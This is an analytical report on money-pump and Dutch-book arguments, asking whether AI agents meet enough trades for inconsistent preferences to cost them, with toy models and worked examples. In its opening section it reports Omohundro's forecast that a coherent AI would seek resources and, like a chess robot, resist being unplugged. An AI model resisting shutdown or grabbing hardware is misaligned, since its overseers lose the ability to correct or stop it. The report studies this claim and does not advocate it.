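# Whether AI agents meet enough trades for inconsistent preferences to cost them

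## How inconsistency can cost an agent, and why this is said to shape AI

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should choose among its options. Some of its results show that an agent whose preferences contradict one another can accept a series of trades, each of which it wants to make, and end up with less than it had at the start. Since about 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have used these results to predict that AI systems will lose such inconsistencies as they become more capable, and will end up acting as though they were maximising a single measure of value.

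The simplest case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The host is about to serve a slice of mushroom but offers to switch it to pineapple for one penny, and the diner pays. Just before the pineapple arrives, the host offers to switch it to onion for free, and the diner accepts. The host then offers to switch the onion to mushroom, also for free, and the diner accepts again. The diner preferred the new slice in every trade, but ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less.

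Preferences that run in a circle like this are *cyclic*, and a *money pump* is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean offers a new professor three contracts and charges $20 each time the professor swaps one for another they like better. After three swaps, the professor has paid $60 and holds the original contract again, so the dean can repeat the offers.

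Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that it shouldn't matter whether one person or another has the penny. He replies that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody else receives. If the host keeps the penny, the loss is *exploitation*, meaning that the agent loses through its own inconsistency and a *counterparty*, whoever is on the other side of the trade, gains. If the diner only loses time, it is *waste*. Losses through lies, ignorance or weak bargaining are a separate matter. Gustafsson asks that a money pump work even on an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

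Inconsistent beliefs can also cost money. Using Yudkowsky's numbers, suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. A ticket that pays $1 on heads then seems worth 60 cents to them, and one that pays $1 on tails seems worth 70 cents. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.30, exactly one pays out, so they lose 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however events turn out. Probabilities that sum to less than 1 can make an agent refuse good deals. Someone whose probabilities for all the possible outcomes sum to 0.9 will turn down a guaranteed 1.1 apples in exchange for one apple, because they value the 1.1 apples at only 0.99.

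### What it takes to be consistent

An agent that avoids all this behaves like an *expected utility maximiser*. It acts as if it gave each outcome a number (a utility), multiplied that number by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of option X.

Suppose an agent values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Someone offers to sell it a coin flip for one apple, with heads paying an orange and tails paying three plums. The flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so the agent takes it. An agent can choose this way without doing the calculation. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives and spends the budget as well as possible. His spending will look as if he puts one fixed dollar price on a life, even if he refuses to think of a figure. An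 agent is *coherent* if its choices fit one consistent set of preferences and probabilities that expected utility theory can represent, and *incoherent* otherwise.

Gustafsson lists four conditions that together guarantee this, at least for gambles with a finite number of outcomes. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the diner's. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Continuity requires, roughly, that a high enough chance of the best outcome can always make up for a small risk of the worst. He finds money pumps against agents that violate any of the first three. For continuity he finds only what is "almost" a money-pump argument, so the case for full expected utility has a gap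 even in theory.

Independence is the condition people most famously violate, in a pattern called the Allais paradox. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet they would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an even chance of getting nothing added to each option. Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump with a switch that selects either A, the certain $1 million, or B, the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin flip will decide whether the person gets the selected option or nothing. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to B, because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If they win the flip, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay a second penny to move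 the switch back to A.

That second offer has to come after the coin has landed and before the gamble is played, from someone willing to move the switch for a price. If nobody makes it, the person has paid a penny for a gamble they preferred, and has not lost out.

### The forecast about AI

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving software, applied the argument to AI in a September 2007 talk. The older proofs started from axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept, but a machine that developed in some complicated way has no obvious reason to accept them. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) suggests that a stronger argument is that breaking the axioms wastes an agent's resources. Omohundro used the term "vulnerability" for any pattern that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the agent's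 own standards. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so spends the day driving. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such patterns, whatever its original design, and would end up as the rational agent of economics textbooks.

This matters because Omohundro thought such an agent would go on to seek resources and protect itself, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the agent is switched off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that even a robot built to play chess would resist being unplugged and try to acquire more hardware unless its designers took great care.

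Yudkowsky's own version, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, written for the technical explanation site Arbital, is more guarded. His agent pays $50 for each of three taxi rides around the San Francisco Bay and ends up where it started, $150 poorer. The agent or its programmers may notice the loss without knowing any theorem, and a training process that rewards good results will tend to favour versions that stay put. He concludes that people will be unable to predict any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent, because the agent can also find and fix whatever a human can foresee and considers harmful enough to care about. He allows for exceptions. An incoherence might do no damage and so not be worth even a little computing power to fix. The training that made the agent capable might also fail to remove one particular fault, or the system might get its abilities from enormous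 computing power applied to fixed algorithms and never revise itself.

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. If an agent's preferences break the conditions for expected utility, there is a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it certainly worse off.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses, because a great deal of work and competition will go into making them competent, and losing in this way is a failure of competence.
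3. So advanced AI systems will meet the conditions, and will act as expected utility maximisers.

Even leaving aside the trouble with continuity, the first premise is about trades that could be offered. In Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument, the agent pays for what it could have kept "in some possible situation". A possible situation is enough for his purpose, which is to show that certain preferences are irrational. The second premise is a prediction, and it relies on effort being spent on losses that somebody has reason to care about. An offer that nobody ever makes causes no loss, so a reader can accept every theorem behind the first premise and still doubt the second.

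Omohundro argued that natural selection creates pressure for rational behaviour "only in the situations that actually occur", and that markets penalise only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. His example was a bird that discovered its reflection in the bumper of his family's car when he was young. It took the reflection for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Birds that had evolved among such bumpers would have lost the habit, because those that ignored the reflection would have left more young. He thought a self-improving machine would be different because it would consider every possible vulnerability in advance.

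That closes only part of the gap. A machine that looks ahead can also estimate how likely each threat is, and it will give low priority to repairing a weakness that only an extraordinary run of offers could expose. Omohundro's wording allows for this, saying that the machine will want to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Yudkowsky attaches a similar condition, that the fix take a reasonable amount of computation.

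### Where the pressure comes from, and when it binds

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes three ways coherence theorems could affect real agents in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). The agent itself may have an incentive to reform its preferences. The process that produces it, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may have an incentive to make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. All three can be called *coherence pressure*. Grace works through only the first and says that she expects the other two to be similar but has not thought them through.

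Grace answers an objection, which she attributes to Rohin Shah, another AI-safety researcher, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground could be getting exactly the twitches it wants. If so, nothing is ever incoherent and no pressure towards coherence arises. Grace replies that what counts is the preferences an agent really has. She imagines an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but doesn't allow anyone to attend them. An observer could say the assistant wanted this exact sequence, but if it in fact wants a good membership and wants its user to have money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it is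 giving money away, and both it and its makers have a reason to fix this.

An agent can have a reason to change and still never change. "We don't know how strong such forces are", Grace writes, pointing out that people still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She gives this limited weight, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans just as long, and because the pressure depends on how hard it is for a particular creature to reform.

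That dependence on cost can be written down. Coherence pressure *binds* when the losses an agent actually meets exceed the cost of removing the inconsistency. Let *n* be the number of offers bearing on the inconsistency that the agent meets over the period a repair would last, where an offer may come from a trader or just from circumstances, as with a road that invites another lap. Let *l* be the average loss per offer, and *c* the cost of the repair, including any useful behaviour that it spoils. The pressure binds when

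*n* × *l* > *c*.

The diner and Gustafsson's professor have the same fault in their preferences. Suppose repairing it costs $100. The diner loses a penny for every three offers, so the repair would pay for itself only after 30,000 offers. The professor loses $20 an offer, so the losses reach $120 with the sixth offer, which completes the second circuit.

Which losses matter depends on which of Grace's routes is shaping the agent. An agent that reforms itself looks at its own losses. A developer that runs a million copies of one model can add up the losses across all of them. 30,000 offers in total is then only three for every hundred copies, though the developer may not care much if the pennies belong to its customers. If the pressure comes from rivals, an inconsistency can survive for a long time when every competitor has some worse fault.

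The values of *n*, *l* and *c* depend on which trades come along, who can profit from them and how developers train their models. No theorem supplies these values, so the following sections try to estimate them.

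## Which offers make an inconsistent agent lose, and how many it takes

A single offer rarely guarantees that an inconsistent agent will lose. A sure loss usually takes several offers in the right combination, and the number depends on which condition for expected utility the agent breaks. The number is easiest to count for an agent that swaps whenever it prefers the new option to what it holds, without remembering earlier trades or planning for later ones. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this *myopic choice*.

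### The shortest losing sequences

It takes three swaps to exploit an agent with cyclic preferences over three options. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but can taste the difference that two lumps make. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. The drinker also has a sweet tooth and prefers three lumps to one. If the drinker starts with one lump, somebody has to offer three lumps, then two, then one. If the offer of two lumps comes first, the drinker turns it down and the cycle doesn't start.

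The agent must also be willing to pay a fee. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. One lap can cost the agent at most the sum of what it would pay for each swap. The coffee drinker might pay 20 cents for the sweeter cup and one cent for each of the two swaps that remove a lump they can't taste, for a total of 22 cents a lap. A cycle of five options with no shortcuts would take five swaps.

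An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money in only two swaps. Suppose someone prefers an apple and a penny to the apple alone, but can't rank either against an orange. They aren't indifferent between the apple and the orange, because then the extra penny would settle the choice. They may trade the apple and the penny for the orange, then trade the orange for the apple, and end up a penny poorer.

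They may also refuse, since their preferences don't favor accepting either swap. If they stop after the first one, the counterparty has only traded an orange for an apple and a penny. Gustafsson calls such sequences "implausible as exploitation schemes" for this reason, although he still thinks they show that incomplete preferences are irrational. If the agent flips a coin for each swap, it accepts both one time in four.

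Violations of independence need offers around a chance event. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Let this person hold a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of turning into the one-in-two gamble on $3 million, and is otherwise worthless. Overall, the ticket gives them a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Gustafsson's money pump then has two offers:

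- Before the draw, the counterparty offers to take a small fee and make no further offers.
- If the person refuses and the ticket turns into the gamble, the counterparty offers to swap the gamble for a certain $1 million.

Someone who plans ahead knows that they would accept the $1 million, so refusing the fee leaves them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like that less than the ticket, so they pay, even though they could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. An agent that considers each offer on its own avoids this loss. It refuses the fee because it prefers the ticket without a fee, and if the second offer comes, it accepts something it prefers.

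Yudkowsky's switch, which the person pays to move before the chance event and again after it, does make an agent that doesn't plan lose money. In an earlier version, from *The Allais Paradox* (2008), the choice is between a certain $24,000 and a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. The game has a 66% chance of ending at noon with no prize, and otherwise leaves five minutes for the second offer. The person pays one penny if the game ends at noon and two if it continues, so the average loss is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34 cents.

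No sequence of offers guarantees a loss for an agent whose preferences violate continuity. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. If they have two bars and a one-in-a-million risk of dying, they will pay some fixed amount, say a cent, to remove the risk, and they will pay the same cent if the risk is one in a billion. They would almost always have survived anyway, so they almost always get nothing for the cent. A single offer is enough to cause this loss, but the loss isn't certain, because once in a billion times the cent saves their life. Gustafsson thinks that being open to such near-certain losses is still a sign of irrationality, though he concedes that someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar may have a defence.

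A Dutch book works only if the agent bets on every outcome. Suppose an agent will pay 52 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.02 for a certain $1 and loses 2 cents. If it buys only the rain ticket, it will gain 48 cents or lose 52, and the price might be right. The agent can buy the tickets in either order and from different sellers, but it has to buy both before the weather is known. In a race with ten horses and ticket prices that sum to $1.02, it would have to buy all ten tickets, since with nine it might still hold the winner.

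The seller also can't save time by offering the two rain tickets as a package. Together they always pay $1 and cost $1.02, so the agent will refuse them if it can value a guaranteed dollar correctly.

### When the offers come at random

Someone who knows about a cycle can make the three necessary offers in a row. An agent that meets offers nobody has arranged may have to wait a long time for them. How long can be worked out in a toy model, which is made up for illustration and doesn't come from any published work. It makes the following assumptions:

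- There are 100 goods, and the agent holds one of them.
- Each offer names one of the 100 goods at random, with equal chances, regardless of earlier offers.
- The agent pays 1 cent to swap whenever it prefers the offered good to the one it holds. Otherwise it does nothing.
- The agent prefers each of the three best goods to all of the other 97. Among the three best, its preferences run in a circle.

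While the agent holds one of the three best goods, it would swap it for only one of the hundred goods. Each random offer therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a swap, so a swap takes 100 offers on average. A full lap takes three swaps, or an average of 300 random offers, and costs the agent 3 cents. A counterparty who chooses the offers needs only three. With 1,000 goods, a lap would take an average of 3,000 random offers, but the counterparty would still need three.

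At this rate, the random offers cost the agent one cent per hundred. If repairing the preferences costs $100, the repair pays for itself after a million random offers, or after 10,000 offers that a counterparty has chosen.

The cycle is also at the very top of the agent's ranking, which is the worst place for it. Suppose that *k* other goods rank above the cycle, and that the agent ranks these consistently. From any good in the cycle, there are now *k* + 1 offers that it would accept: the next good in the cycle, and the *k* better ones. All of them are equally likely, so the chance that the next swap stays inside the cycle is 1/(*k* + 1). If the agent takes one of the better goods, it never comes back. To complete a lap, it has to stay inside the cycle three times in a row:

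P(a full lap before leaving) = 1/(*k* + 1)³

With one better good, this is 1/2³, or 1 in 8. With nine better goods, it is 1/10³, or 1 in 1,000.

The average loss from laps follows from the same formula. If *q* is the chance that the agent completes a lap before leaving the cycle, the chance that it completes at least two is *q*², and so on, so it completes *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + ... = *q*/(1 − *q*) laps on average. At 3 cents a lap, this gives the average losses in the table. The agent has a *k* in 100 chance of leaving at each offer, so it leaves after 100/*k* offers on average.

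| Goods ranked above the cycle | Chance of a full lap before leaving | Average offers before leaving | Average total loss from full laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | Never leaves | 1 cent per 100 offers, without limit |
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 100 | 0.43 cents |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 33 | 0.05 cents |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 0.003 cents |

With even one better good, the total loss from laps averages less than half a cent, however many offers come afterwards. No repair that costs more than that is worth making. (The agent may also pay for a swap or two inside the cycle without finishing a lap. With one better good, these fees and the laps together average one cent. A consistent agent that works its way up a ranking one good at a time pays fees like these too.)

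The figures assume that the agent starts inside the cycle. If it starts with a good ranked below the cycle, it may never enter. The first of the *k* + 3 best goods that it reaches is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of entering the cycle is 3/(*k* + 3). With nine goods ranked above the cycle, that chance is 1 in 4, and the chance of ever completing a lap falls to 1 in 4,000.

The agent is safe here because somebody offers the better goods at a price it will pay. A counterparty who wanted to exploit the agent would not offer those goods, and the cycle would then cost the agent 3 cents for every three offers, wherever the cycle was in its ranking.

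Random offers cost an agent much more when its preferences are inconsistent throughout than when they contain a single cycle. Suppose a coin flip fixed its preference between each pair of the 100 goods. It almost certainly has no good that it prefers to all the others, so it never stops trading. It accepts about half of the offers it gets and pays an average of about half a cent per offer, or $100 after roughly 20,000 offers.

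### Prices as offers

Most people's everyday trades are purchases, where prices take the place of the swaps in a money pump. Economists study purchases using *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, economists infer that the shopper prefers the first. Two purchases can then imply contradictory preferences.

Say a shopper has $10 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

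| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's prices | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Tuesday's prices | $8 (bought on Monday) | $10 (bought) |

On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2. If prices keep alternating like this, a trader who can store fruit can buy each basket when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper when the shopper pays $10 for it. The trader makes $2 on each basket, or $4 for every $20 the shopper spends. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) propose measuring how serious a violation is by the amount a trader could extract this way, and apply the measure to households' food purchases.

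A trader can sometimes profit from a consistent shopper. Suppose someone has $5 to spend when apples and pears cost $1 each, and $20 when they cost $2 each. They would sensibly buy more fruit the second time, and a trader who had stored cheap fruit could make money by selling it to them. But they couldn't have afforded the larger basket the first time, so the purchases don't contradict each other. What counts as a money pump depends on what consistency means, and *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses two kinds of money pump that correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

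Whether a contradiction can show up depends on the budgets. Suppose a shopper always spends a full $10 budget, and both prices double. Everything the shopper can afford now was also affordable before, but the old basket is now out of reach, so the new purchase can't reveal a preference over the old one. As long as prices only rise or fall in the same proportion, one budget always contains the other. A shopper who spends the whole budget will then never make contradictory purchases, whatever their preferences, and no trader can profit from a contradiction.

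The two days' choices can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross and each day's basket would cost less than the budget at the other day's prices. On Monday, a shopper who buys *x* apples can afford (10 − *x*)/2 pears. At Tuesday's prices, that basket would cost 2*x* + (10 − *x*)/2 = 5 + 1.5*x* dollars, which is less than $10 only if *x* is below 3⅓. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 10, a third of Monday's possible baskets can be part of a contradiction. By symmetry, so can a third of Tuesday's. A shopper who picked a basket at random each day, with all points on the budget line equally likely, would have a 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 9, chance of contradicting themselves.

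In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars suggested a calculation like this to check studies of whether consumers are consistent. The researcher simulates shoppers who choose at random from the study's budgets and counts how many make inconsistent choices. If few do, it means little that the real shoppers looked consistent. In the apples and pears example, eight out of nine random shoppers would look consistent. With ten separate pairs of days like these, 69% of random shoppers would be inconsistent at least once (1 − (8/9)¹⁰), and with forty pairs, 99% would.

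Bronars's check was meant for researchers, but it also helps show how exposed an agent is. If relative prices hardly move, even random choices will rarely contradict each other, and there is little to exploit. In the example, random shoppers whose choices contradict each other could lose an average of $5 out of $20. Only one in nine makes such choices, so the average loss across all random shoppers is about 56 cents per pair of days.

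### One-off, sparse and repeated offers

Only some losing sequences can be repeated immediately. In *Money pumping*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2009) calls a money pump *strong* if it returns both sides to the situation they started in without a lottery being drawn. The counterparty can then start again, until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences. A *weak* money pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, but a lottery is drawn along the way, so the counterparty needs a new lottery to repeat it.

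Armstrong shows that strong and weak money pumps each correspond to a condition for expected utility. If an agent's preferences are complete and continuous, it is immune to strong money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. If they are also transitive, it is immune to weak money pumps if and only if they satisfy independence. So the diner with circular preferences among pizzas can lose pennies repeatedly, while a person who makes the choices in the Allais paradox loses them once per gamble.

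None of the sequences above can guarantee a loss for an agent that considers each offer on its own and only ever gets one. Cycles, incomplete preferences, violations of independence and Dutch books all need at least two offers. The continuity case needs only one, but the loss isn't certain.

If offers are sparse, it matters whether the agent's position lasts until the next offer. In a cycle it does, so each swap brings the agent closer to a loss, however long the gap before the next. In the model with 100 goods and the cycle at the top, an agent that gets one random offer a day will take 300 days to complete a lap and lose less than 4 cents a year. A Dutch book has a deadline, because the second ticket has to be offered before the bet on rain is settled. The switch in *The Allais Paradox* has one too, since the second offer has to come within five minutes. To collect 1.34 cents on average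 from that switch, the counterparty also has to stage a gamble that pays out thousands of dollars on average, unless the agent already owns one.

An inconsistent agent loses most from repeated offers, especially when a counterparty chooses them. If its preferences are cyclic and each trade carries a 1-cent fee, it then loses a cent per offer. An agent with incomplete preferences loses less. Suppose it chooses between an apple and an orange by coin flip, and someone keeps offering it the fruit it doesn't have and charges a cent for each move back to the apple. Going from apple to orange and back takes four offers on average, so the agent loses an average of a cent every four offers. An agent vulnerable to Dutch books loses money every time there is a new event to bet on.

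It isn't always obvious that the agent has lost anything, though. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong considers someone who dislikes uncertainty and pays him to remove it. He could be exploiting them or selling them relief from worry. He thinks most people would see this as a service at the time, but would feel afterwards that he had money-pumped them, especially if he did it again.

### Small inconsistencies and small losses

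So far, whether *n* × *l* > *c* holds has depended mostly on *n*. The loss per offer, *l*, depends partly on how inconsistent the agent is, which can be measured in several ways. For purchases, *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* traces the literature back to Sydney Afriat, who in 1973 proposed measuring how much each budget has to be adjusted before the contradictions disappear. In the apples and pears example, both budgets have to shrink by a fifth, from $10 to $8. Other measures count the contradictions or find the largest consistent set of purchases. These measures can give different results. A shopper who contradicts themselves a hundred times over a cent each has many violations, but a trader would gain little from exploiting them.

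Doubling the bets in a Dutch book doubles the certain loss without making the agent's probabilities any more incoherent. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld therefore developed a measure that divides the loss by the size of the bets. Their 2002 paper *Measures of incoherence* gives the example of a bookmaker who will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for a $1 ticket against it. After buying both for $1.20, the bookmaker is certain to get back $1 and lose 20 cents.

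There are several reasonable ways to measure the size of the bets. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) proposed two indices, based on the bookmaker's rate of loss and the gambler's rate of profit. Dividing the 20-cent loss by the most the bookmaker could lose on the two bets taken separately, $1.20, gives 17%. Dividing it by the most the gambler could lose, 80 cents, gives 25%. For the agent with the rain tickets at 52 and 50 cents, the loss is 2 cents on either $1.02 or 98 cents, which is about 2% both ways.

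The smaller the incoherence, the closer in size the two bets must be to guarantee a loss. Schervish and colleagues show that the bookmaker with the 60-cent prices loses for certain as long as the larger bet is less than 1.5 times the smaller. The range is much narrower for the rain tickets. An agent that buys 100 tickets on rain loses for certain only if it also buys between 97 and 103 tickets on no rain. If it buys only 90 tickets on no rain, it pays $52 + $45 = $97 in total and makes $3 when it rains, because it collects $100.

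Schervish and colleagues also find incoherence in a common scientific habit. They consider a statistician who has to decide from one noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The statistician always uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0, however noisy the instrument is. Their figures can be read as claims about how likely 0 is:

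- When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a 5% test instead of a 10% test avoids 5 mistakes in every 100 cases where the answer is 0, and adds 13 mistakes in every 100 cases where it is 1. This is worth it only if 0 has a probability of at least 72%.
- When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a 5% test instead of a 1% test adds 4 mistakes in every 100 cases where the answer is 0, and avoids 9 in every 100 where it is 1. This is worth it only if 0 has a probability of at most 70%.

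The statistician acts as though the probability of the same hypothesis were both above 72% and below 70%. Somebody who could bet against both positions would win about 2.4 cents for every dollar the statistician put at risk, or about 8 cents with the best choice of tests to trade. But Schervish and colleagues point out that classical statisticians aren't willing to bet on their inferences, so the bets that would turn this incoherence into a loss aren't on offer.

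When the bets are on offer, a small rate of loss can still add up if the stakes are large, but the theory doesn't guarantee large stakes. Bruno de Finetti's definition of coherence, which Schervish and colleagues start from, assumes only that a person will accept sufficiently small bets at their stated prices. Suppose an agent will buy one ticket that pays $1 on each side of one event every day, and that making its probabilities coherent would cost $100. If each ticket costs 60 cents, the agent loses 20 cents a day, and fixing its probabilities would recover the $100 in 500 days. If the tickets cost 52 and 50 cents, it loses 2 cents a day, and recovering the $100 would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

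## What a counterparty needs in order to profit

A bookmaker who sells an agent both rain tickets makes 2 cents. To do this, the bookmaker has to know what the agent will pay, have both tickets to sell, notice that the two prices add up to more than a dollar, and find an agent that doesn't add them up itself. Anyone who wants to profit from an inconsistent agent needs some version of these four things. If any of them is missing, the agent stays inconsistent but doesn't lose money.

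### Knowing what the agent wants

A counterparty can't see an agent's preferences directly. The model with 100 goods has 4,950 pairs of goods, and a counterparty looking for one hidden cycle may have to learn the agent's preference in every pair. If each question costs a cent, asking about all of them would cost $49.50. If the counterparty earns 3 cents per lap of the cycle, it would need 1,650 laps to earn this back, and the agent would have to keep the same preferences throughout.

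Learning an agent's preferences is easier when the agent is a computer program. Someone who can run a copy of an AI model can try thousands of offers on it before making a real offer to the version that controls the money.

A loss also doesn't count as exploitation if the counterparty profits by knowing more than the agent. Someone who knows that a race is fixed can take money from a perfectly coherent bettor. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, therefore requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent does. A bookmaker needs the agent's probabilities to set up a Dutch book, so under this requirement the agent has to know them too. Rabinowicz points out that knowing how strongly one believes something isn't trivial. If an observer has worked out an agent's probabilities from its behaviour and the agent hasn't, part of the loss is due to the agent's ignorance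 of its own probabilities.

Groups can be inconsistent in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. Suppose a company's three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. A supplier could exploit this only if it knew how the directors would vote on each pair. Companies in very competitive industries still decide by majority vote, which suggests that they lose little this way, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

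### Having something to offer

Some philosophers who doubt the forecast about AI give the example of an AI system with exploitable preferences about a rare mineral. Only someone with access to the mineral can profit from those preferences.

Holding the goods needed for the trades can be expensive. If the system's preferences run in a circle among three lots of the mineral and it holds one, the counterparty has to own the other two. If each lot is worth $1 million and the counterparty borrows at 5% a year, holding two lots costs $100,000 a year, or about $274 a day. If the system will pay $50 for each swap, a full circle of three swaps brings in $150, so the counterparty needs nearly two circles a day to cover the interest.

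These philosophers conclude that immunity to exploitation has no benefit if nobody will ever attempt it. In this report's terms, that is the case where *n* is zero.

They also argue that immunity to money pumps protects an agent less than it seems to, even when somebody wants to exploit the agent. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from understanding a company better than the people who sell them shares, employers who underpay rely on economic power, and governments back their demands with threats of force. All of these methods work on an agent with perfectly coherent preferences, so a counterparty whose money pump fails can try one of them instead.

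Making an agent's preferences coherent saves it less if a counterparty has other ways to take its money. Suppose a counterparty could take $1,000 from an agent with a money pump, or $900 by lying to it. Making the agent coherent saves it only $100, because the counterparty can lie instead. The agent's developers might have saved it more by using the same effort to teach it to recognise lies.

The other methods also have drawbacks. Lying can lead to a lawsuit and works only if the agent believes the lie, whereas a money pump consists of honest offers. Some counterparties will be able to make such offers and have no better way to take the agent's money, so immunity to money pumps still has some value.

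Violations of continuity are hard to exploit for a different reason. Suppose an AI system gives infinite weight to preventing some catastrophe, and somebody promises to prevent it for £100. The system need not accept, because the person may be lying and the £100 might reduce the risk more if spent elsewhere.

### Finding the losing sequence

A counterparty who knows all of an agent's preferences still has to find the trades that lead to a loss, which is easy for simple goods. If an agent has a strict preference between every two of 100 goods, and those preferences contain a cycle, they contain a cycle of three goods. A computer can check all 161,700 sets of three almost instantly. Finding a Dutch book on a ten-horse race only requires adding up ten prices.

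Finding a sure profit is much harder when the bets are about many connected events. Thirty events that may or may not happen can turn out in more than a billion combinations. Suppose an agent is certain of each of 50 statements about these events, such as "either the mine opens, or the bridge closes and the election is late". It will pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the 50 statements can't all be true at once, a counterparty who sells the agent all 50 tickets at $1 each collects $50 and pays out at most $49.

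The seller can be certain of this profit only if they know that no combination of events makes all 50 statements true. Checking whether a list of such statements can all be true together is known in computer science as the satisfiability problem. Nobody has a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Allowing prices between $0 and $1 doesn't make it easier in general to find a certain profit, because the problem still includes the case where every price is exactly $1.

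This limit applies to the hardest cases. Programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly, and sometimes three of the 50 statements obviously contradict each other. A counterparty can also sell the tickets on a good guess that the statements conflict and make money on average, but it then needs enough money to cover its losses when the guess is wrong.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this kind of limit part of a definition of good reasoning, which they called logical induction. Their theory is about a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works as follows:

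- Every day, the reasoner posts prices for tickets on statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly lists the statements that have proofs.
- A *trader* is a program that looks at the prices and decides which tickets to buy and sell that day. An efficient trader is one whose computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
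- A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. What is possible on a given day depends on what the process has proved by then.
- The reasoner meets the standard if no efficient trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that an algorithm can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow to be of practical use.

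Suppose some of the statements are about digits of π that no efficient trader can calculate in time. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in them either, the reasoner's prices for statements like "this digit is a 7" will settle at about 10 cents. A much slower program that could calculate the digits would win 90 cents on every ticket it bought for a digit that was a 7. The standard doesn't count losses to that program, so the reasoner can lose to it forever and still count as a good reasoner. If the standard included slower traders, the reasoner would have to do better.

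The standard also allows any finite loss. A trader may win $1,000 from the reasoner's early mistakes, as long as its winnings don't grow without limit. On a particular day, the prices for a statement and its opposite might add up to $1.03. The total only has to approach $1 in the long run, with no deadline.

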